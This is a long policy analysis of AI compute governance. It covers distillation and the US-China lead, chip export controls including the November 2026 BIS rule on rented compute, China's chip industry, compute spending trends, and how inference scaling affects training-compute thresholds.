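A lead of 13 months with r = 16 implies that G is about 13. If distillation has the same effect as quadrupling the follower's chips, r falls from 16 to 4, which halves the lead because ln 4 is half of ln 16.

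The result is sensitive to both inputs. G is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a G of 13 implies that efficiency improves only about 2.6-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the published estimates. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead, G is 50, and the compute advantage alone produces a lead of 8.5 months. Distillation would then account for perhaps two months of catching up.

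Estimates of r also vary. A different IFP report puts the US advantage over China at about 10, which gives a lead of 10.8 months if G is 13. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the US had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. That ratio of 5.3 gives a lead of 7.8 months, which is close to the observed lag even without accounting for distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP's figure of 16 compares individual companies, and national totals may understate that difference.

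The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is also thin. IFP based it partly on the experiments with R1 and Qwen, which used a few benchmarks, fairly small students and a teacher whose reasoning was fully visible. Subtracting 6.5 months from the 13-month lead attributed to compute alone gives roughly the lag that researchers already observe, which implies that published methods, cheaper data and stolen secrets contributed almost nothing. If they did help, either distillation contributed less than 6.5 months or compute alone would have produced a lead longer than 13 months.

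Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's other report cites a US industry estimate of about seven extra months. These estimates agree, but they may be based on the same scarce evidence, and US companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, wants governments to act against both distillation and evasion of chip controls, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

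### Attempts to stop it

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China denies US accusations that its companies extract capabilities from American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use.

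US companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to collect it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the amount of data distillers obtain by 90–99%. OpenAI hired or assigned testers to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. The measures may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

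A 90–99% cut in data may reduce what followers learn by a smaller proportion. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's models. Such a cut would leave 1 to 10 billion, and distilling R1 took about 4 billion. Newer skills, such as working on a large software project for hours, may take much more data, so the cut could still limit followers substantially.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. It also describes tighter limits on renting chips abroad, which could lengthen the lag too, so a longer lag wouldn't by itself show that the defences against distillation had worked.

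### Open weights and harms that need only small models

People who download published weights don't need a training run that a government could detect or forbid. A rule on training can require the original developer to test the model or keep the weights private, but only if the government has authority over that developer. Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so a US or European rule might not apply to the developers who decide whether to publish them.

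Running the largest open models still requires expensive hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips to serve it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. A government could therefore have some leverage over who runs the largest models, at least until someone distils them into smaller ones.

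Some harms don't require a large model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Developers can shrink these further by storing each weight with less precision. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Using data on more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

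He then estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images. He took the scale of each campaign from a real case, divided it into tasks such as writing posts or generating audio, and measured the computation for each task on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He ran many simulations to account for variation in details such as message length and image quality. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, could handle every campaign, even at the highest estimates.

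The simulations tested whether an attacker could generate enough material, but not whether the material would deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for all the campaigns. They seem to be good enough for some tasks. He cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. His results don't apply to harms that depend on frontier capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities that only the best models can find.

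Lowering compute limits enough to cover these campaigns would also restrict a great deal of ordinary work. Puri measured several legitimate uses, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems, and each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

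## Whether chips and chip-making are spreading

A follower that copies methods, distils a stronger model or fine-tunes open weights still has to train on somebody's chips. Premise 4 of the argument for acting early is that chips, and the ability to make them, are spreading to more owners and more countries. The evidence that chips are spreading is strong. Large data centres full of advanced chips have gone up across South-East Asia since 2022, and Chinese AI companies rent many of them. The evidence is much weaker for the spread of chip-making. A few companies in the US, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands still control production of the best chips, and China, which has tried hardest to join them, is well behind.

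### Who controls each step of production

At least four steps in making an AI chip can be done by only a few companies. The first is design. Nvidia supplies most of the AI chips on the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. The second is fabrication at the smallest scales, which TSMC dominates. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories but do much less of this business. The third is lithography, where TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

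The fourth step is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one US company, Micron, make nearly all of it. A country that could fabricate good processors would still need this memory to make competitive AI chips.

Most of the factories are outside the US, but they use American technology, and US export law claims authority over foreign products that depend on that technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has extended its use of this authority in steps, starting with the October 2022 restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment described in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and adding high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs'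 *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the December rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

A Chinese commentary published by Fudan University lists similar control points (chip design, fabrication, software tools, memory and model training) and complains that the list keeps growing. It argues that US controls have outgrown the "small yard" with a high fence that US officials used to describe.

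The United States has also backed away from chip export controls at times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

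### What China can make

Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the US in making the best chips. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful chips, compensates by connecting large numbers of weaker ones, and it says these clusters approach the performance of leading American hardware. This takes more chips and electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, but chips are scarcer. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029. According to the two companies' specifications, these will still be slower than Nvidia's best.

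Huawei's output has also been small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each of those chips had matched an H100, together they would have provided only about a sixth of the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad in November 2026, which ChinaTalk estimates at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's production may have grown a good deal since June 2025.

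ChinaTalk's figures also allow a rough estimate of the total compute available to China. It estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. If nearly all the rented chips are in such clusters, China can use about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which 3.6 million are suitable for frontier training. About 2.4 million of those 3.6 million are not rented. They include Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally and others that smugglers brought in, so this number is a poor guide to how much China can manufacture.

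One large training run needs only a modest number of chips. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat the Grok 4 run in about four months if the whole site could work on one job as efficiently as a cluster of Nvidia chips, which is doubtful. Hindustan Times reports that China's leading AI companies have kept using Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages of training, even though the Chinese government has been pressing them to buy domestic chips.

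People familiar with DeepSeek told the newspaper that the company has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 is competitive and DeepSeek trained it mainly on those chips, it would be the clearest evidence so far that Chinese hardware can support frontier training. Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US government documents have begun to use in place of AI.) He also said that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training.

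### Why a small share can be enough

A government that asks how well it controls the world's chips can measure either the share that it can see or the number that it can't. The two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's tracker, for example, covered about 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. But if the worldwide total was still only the 15 million H100-equivalents of January, more than 8 million were somewhere else. About 3,250 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, so those 8 million could make up some 2,600 clusters of that size. (Governments can see much more than Epoch AI can, so many of these chips are not hidden from them.)

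The problem gets worse with time even if the visible share stays the same. Suppose that the world has N chips, that governments can track a share s of them, and that each chip can perform c FLOP in a year. If a dangerous capability takes C FLOP to reach, the untracked chips could train this many models with it each year:

runs = (1 − s) × N × c ÷ C

If the number of chips grows by a factor of h each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g, the number of training runs that could reach that capability grows by a factor of h × g. Suppose that governments track 99% of 15 million H100s and that the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the untracked 1% could train about 19 such models in a year. If the world's stock of chips doubles each year, g is 3 and governments still track 99%, the untracked chips could train about 670 a year two years later. To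 keep that number from rising above 19, governments would have to track 99.83% of chips after one year and 99.97% after two.

Chips scattered among many owners pose less danger, because they can't easily be used together to train one model. A secret developer needs a large group of chips that work together, which is easier to notice. Smuggling and research on splitting training runs across sites both weaken that protection, though nobody knows by how much.

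A rival's share of computing power matters most to a government that wants to keep that rival behind the frontier, while the absolute amount matters most to one that wants to keep a fixed capability away from everyone. The same hardware can therefore look trivial by one measure and alarming by the other. Before the US restricted rentals in November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad by 2029. ChinaTalk calls this small next to the 56 gigawatts expected in the US by the end of 2026, and it is small as a share. But at the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimated for the Huawei site, 4 gigawatts would support about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which together would need less than a week to do as much computation as the Grok 4 training run.

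One company can account for a worrying number of chips. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 240,000 H100s at 2025 prices, which is under 2% of the world total but more than xAI needed for Grok 4. The case is unresolved, and it isn't clear how many of the chips Chinese companies ended up using.

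### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Early US controls covered the sale of chips, and Chinese companies responded partly by renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips fell in China as it rose in neighbouring countries, where developers built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

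On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and customers from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

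The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

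BIS has tried to anticipate several ways around the limit:

- It adds together all the computing power that a data centre provides to covered companies, along with that of any other data centres that operate with it as a single pool.
- An exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre can't or won't tell it enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.
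- According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may also be necessary when a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- An operator that already has the chips needs a licence to start using them for Chinese customers above the limit, even if it had no part in importing them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. A separate part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories to certify for themselves that an advanced chip isn't meant for a Chinese data centre.

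The limit is low for a frontier developer but not for someone who wants an older capability. 760 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost enough to reach the EU's threshold. In five months, they could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. If efficiency improved three- to tenfold a year, in one to two years they would be enough to train a model with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If BIS kept lowering the limit to prevent this, each reduction would cover more customers who pose no particular danger.

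The rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 for some of these operators and said it would review their requests case by case. As of early December, nobody knew how many existing arrangements BIS would allow to continue.

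It may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over such services. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department considered similar controls in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the power to impose them.

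BIS now maintains that part of the restriction was already in force. It reads existing controls as requiring a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips in a data centre where that company remotely uses more than half the computing power. BIS says companies that understood the law differently should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable.

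### How much delay the rule could buy

ChinaTalk has modelled how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones. By the end of 2028, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay. The headline estimate is a delay of six months, which implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of the rented compute. Stopping all of it would mean a delay of more than ten months.

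The inputs are uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all Chinese compute, but by November the estimate had fallen to a fifth under a new model. ChinaTalk warns readers to treat its numbers as illustrative. An analyst at Hutong Research, an independent Chinese firm, puts the share at about 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

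About half the spread in its results comes from uncertainty about what fraction of rented compute the rule will stop. Nearly all the rented frontier compute that ChinaTalk can identify falls within the rule's legal scope and is easy to find. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But BIS may grant licences freely, and it hasn't said what factors it will consider. Chinese tenants will also still get some of the compute through intermediaries.

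An exemption for "commercial recommender systems" could be the biggest gap. No licence is needed if a data centre's Chinese customers use the chips only to rank or suggest products and content, as a video app does. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. BIS would have to check that such a customer never used the same chips to train a language model. Chris McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, said a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also doesn't clearly cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the US, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

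Politics could weaken enforcement too. BIS had long delayed the rule, and according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two possible futures, one in which the US bargains away its controls in dealings with China and one in which it enforces them robustly, and rates an outcome in between as more likely than either.

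A six-month delay in compute would mean a shorter delay in capability. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies can also catch up by copying, distilling and stealing. Even without these, algorithms would improve while China waited for chips. If its compute would otherwise grow by a factor of h each year, and it gets the full benefit of efficiency gains, the two delays are related as follows:

capability delay = compute delay × ln h ÷ ln (h × g)

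If China's compute would otherwise double every year, losing six months of that growth would delay its capabilities by about ten weeks if g is 3, and about six weeks if g is 10. That is a modest gain for a government trying to keep China from a particular capability. The rule might do more to limit how widely Chinese companies can use a capability once they have it, since ChinaTalk expects the limit to cover large deployments as well as training.

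Some companies could lose far more than the average. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, which combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Another source said the restrictions could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent's president told investors that the restrictions set "everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for new data centres.

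These early reports are weak evidence about the rule's eventual effect. Many come from unnamed sources, and US companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those defences to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented compute to do more damage to the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Banks and suppliers have also been cautious while the rule is new. Lenders paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and they may resume it if BIS starts granting licences.

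Even if the rule were perfectly enforced, China would still have the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that it doesn't rent and that are already in clusters suitable for frontier training. About 4% of them, working together, could repeat the Grok 4 training run. The rule can limit how many large models Chinese companies train and make it slower for them to keep up with the US, but it can't prevent China from training a model at the level of Grok 4.

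### Whether controls use up their own leverage

Critics of export controls argue that each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. If they are right, the controls delay China now, but the US loses leverage sooner than if it had kept selling.

Some developments since 2022 support them. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. This kind of cooperation is hard to undo, because a company that has rewritten its software and trained its engineers for Huawei's hardware has less reason to return to Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that the November rule has turned domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese firms. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays on China's main AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe China's adaptations to the controls as "increasingly durable".

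China wanted its own chip industry before the US began strengthening its controls on advanced chips in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the national plan to 2014, when the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. China would probably have spent heavily on chip-making anyway, so at most part of its effort is due to the controls. The size of that part is uncertain because no one can observe how much China would have done without them.

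Chinese companies have also been slow to switch. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which these developers could only rent or smuggle. After more than three years of controls, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to use 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have provided nearly as much compute as Chinese companies were renting in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

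The period from 2022 to 2026 may not be a fair test of the critics' argument, though. Chinese companies had little reason to use slower chips from Huawei while they could rent the best chips in Malaysia, so this gap in the controls may have held back the substitution that critics predicted. If BIS enforces the new rule, companies will feel much more pressure to switch. Evidence from 2027 and 2028 should therefore be a better test than the evidence so far.

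The effect also depends on what limits Chinese production. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacked customers, a ban on foreign chips would supply the customers and output would rise quickly. If it already sells nearly everything it can make, new demand mostly raises prices and profits, and output rises only after its suppliers build more factories and obtain the necessary machines and memory. Triolo's remark that China's industry struggles to supply enough capacity suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for now.

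A ban on selling or renting Nvidia chips to China should therefore create a market for Huawei, while restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory should limit how much of that market Huawei can supply. Those restrictions also give China a reason to develop its own machines and memory, but ASML needed decades to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, and a Chinese rival would have to do it without most of ASML's suppliers. The US would come closest to the outcome critics fear if it enforced the rule on rented chips but let the restrictions on machines and memory lapse.

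## Whether the most capable models still need scarce compute

Restricting China's supply of chips holds back its best models only if such models still take enormous amounts of compute. So far they do. As training became more efficient, the leading companies spent more to train better models instead of training the same ones for less. This pattern is probably the best objection to the argument that governments are losing leverage. If companies respond to every efficiency gain by buying more chips, governments that control chips could keep their influence over the most capable models, even as older ones become cheaper to train.

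### Why cheaper AI can mean more spending on compute

DeepSeek's R1 led many commentators to predict that AI companies would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed and cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In an essay soon afterwards, Epoch AI also predicted more spending on compute but considered the paradox a poor argument for it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total use. More efficient cars mainly save their owners money, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more.

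Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of AI work halves and customers buy three times as much, spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Epoch AI argues that the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other things, such as human labour, when relative prices change. In the standard model, where σ is constant and the price of AI falls by a factor of k:

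new ratio of AI spending to other spending = old ratio × k^(σ − 1)

A tenfold fall in price multiplies the ratio by about 3.2 at σ = 1.5 and divides it by about 3.2 at σ = 0.5. Economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods in the first case and a gross complement in the second.

The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computation got cheaper, spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as someone who owns a phone gains little from a second one.

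Epoch AI gives two reasons to think AI is still in the growth phase. One is the performance effect, which makes a larger training run more worthwhile because it should produce a better model. The other is that cheaper AI can replace labour. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, while computing hardware made up about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote the essay, so AI that could do any job might justify a hundredfold increase in spending. This depends on AI continuing to open new markets. If progress stopped at good chatbots, nearly everyone would soon have one, and further efficiency gains would reduce spending.

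Whether the most capable models still need scarce compute also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Epoch AI expects the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 to improve even the largest models, which gives leading developers a reason to build bigger ones, while distillation mostly helps developers that are behind.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, so greater efficiency does not always reduce spending. Efficiency may not have caused the rise, however. Companies expected from scaling laws that more compute would produce better models, so they might have spent as much even if algorithms had not improved. For a government that relies on compute being scarce, the cause matters less than whether spending keeps growing.

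### How large the frontier has become

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. Together these roughly account for the growth in compute, so most of it has come from developers spending more.

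Nobody outside the companies knows whether this growth continued in 2026, because the companies haven't published the figures. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run a year later. If growth continued at fivefold a year, the largest runs of November 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) thought that growth in pre-training had already slowed by an unknown amount. A trend line that starts in 2020 would hardly show a slowdown in the last year, especially with the newest models missing. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute, so the largest run doesn't always produce a clearly better model.

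Data centres are harder to keep secret. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the performance of leading machines between 2019 and 2025, so growth has not slowed. These are some of the sites that have held the record, or that their owners expect to be among the largest:

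| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Owner | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Prometheus | February 2026 | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,500,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
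| Hyperion | January 2028 (planned) | 3,700,000 | Meta | Meta |

At 40% utilisation, the whole of Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about ten times as much as the Grok 4 training run needed. Only a handful of companies own or use sites of this size, so a government with authority over them would have few organisations to supervise.

Spending also gives no sign yet that the market for AI compute is saturated. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the same quarter of 2025. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, twice its earlier share. That is more than computing's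 share at its peak in 2000, although the two figures measure slightly different things. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

Some of this money pays for higher prices instead of more computation. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint as models grow. The spending is also getting harder to fund. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. It was Meta's first such quarter since it went public in 2012. If lenders and shareholders lose patience, spending could stop growing even though better models would still benefit from more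 chips.

Despite high total spending, the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15%. On a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, that would leave more than 7 million with everyone else. Much of it belongs to cloud companies or runs ordinary services, but a wealthy newcomer might be able to rent enough for a frontier run. Compute at the frontier is scarce mainly because few organisations can afford that much of it in one place.

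### Where reasoning models and agents use compute

Developers now use much of their compute after pre-training. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning model attempts many problems, and generating those attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Ord. Reasoning models also need more inference once they are on sale, because they write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

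AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the demand, and a company may run thousands of them at once. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. If each token passes through 100 billion weights, at two FLOP per weight, on chips running at 40% utilisation, that would require about 270,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, about 150,000 could have trained Grok 4 in 100 days. Google doesn't publish the size of its models, so the estimate of 270,000 could be several times too high or too low.

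### How well training compute now predicts capability

If a model performs better with more inference compute, a regulator can't judge its capability from training compute alone. Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its developer would stay far below any training-compute threshold meant for the larger model.

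Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this idea on public benchmark results. To score 70% on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He estimates that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires about 25 times as many tokens, although the two token counts here differ only by a factor of about 14. The increase in inference compute may be smaller still, because smaller models use less compute per token.

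The rate of 25 is close to the one in Ord's example. Cutting training compute a thousandfold would require about 16,000 times as many tokens at Ruiloba Portilla's rate, compared with 10,000 at Ord's. How far a developer can substitute tokens for training compute matters more than this difference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ord also acknowledges these plateaus and doesn't think governments should abandon training thresholds.

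A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day also suggests that extra thinking compensates for a lack of training mainly on easier tasks. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. But on a test of customer service agents, the smaller model gained more.

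This evidence has gaps. Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and nearly all the benchmarks cover science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. He also didn't study the effect of having a model try a problem many times and picking the best result. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens a model can use before it stops improving has grown over time, so small models may gain more from using extra tokens in future.

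For now, a FLOP count can help a regulator identify the models most likely to be highly capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts FLOP thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" but argues that governments need other rules for what happens after training. Laws can partly correct the count by including the inference developers run during training.

That kind of inference creates a separate problem for regulators. A developer could have a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without that reasoning, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind used this method in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system. After 36 hours of training, it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well for language models. If it does, Ord warns, a company could substantially improve its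 best model without anyone outside knowing. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, so producing the necessary reasoning is getting much cheaper.

### Chips for large-scale use as a second point of control

Running a model at large scale still takes many chips, and longer reasoning increases the number. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. Ord calculates that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Someone who steals the weights needs just as many chips to run the model at the same scale.

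A government with control over chips could therefore limit how many agents a rival state or a criminal group can run, even after a model has leaked. This would help against dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as thousands of hacking attempts at once. Unlike a rule on training, it would also work against someone who got a model without training it.

This second form of control also has weaknesses. Copies of a model can run separately, so their owner can spread them over many small sites, and more companies can supply suitable chips. Ord therefore expects data-centre monitoring, customer checks by cloud companies and export controls to become less effective. To treat inference and training differently, regulators also need to tell them apart. Software can now do so from the pattern of computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the patterns may converge.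 Reinforcement learning already mixes training with inference. In April 2026 the same paper found no comprehensive scheme for governing inference compute.

### Why controlling the frontier only delays the spread of a fixed capability

Small developers can fall further behind the frontier even as older capabilities come within their reach. Suppose that frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the compute needed for any given capability falls tenfold a year. Three years after Grok 4, the largest training run would use 125 times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Matching Grok 4 would take a thousandth of its original compute, which about 40 H100s could supply in a year. If requirements fell only threefold a year, it would take about 1,500 H100s. A government would still have most of its leverage over the best models of the day, but if it considered Grok 4's capabilities too dangerous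 to spread, it would have lost much of its leverage to stop that.

The need for chips in large-scale use also does little to stop someone who wants to do one terrible thing. If a model uses 25 times as many tokens per answer, a company with a million customers needs 25 times as many chips, but an attacker with a single hard problem may only have to wait a few days. Ord makes a similar point about information on chemical and biological weapons. An attacker who needs good performance on only a few tasks can use a great deal of inference on each, so more models become good enough to misuse.

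Developers are also making models that are easier to run. Ruiloba Portilla compares the number of weights in each model with the number that would make the best use of its training compute, and finds that the ratio falls by about 40% a year. Companies accept the extra training cost because smaller models are cheaper to serve to customers. They are also cheaper to run for anyone else who obtains the weights.

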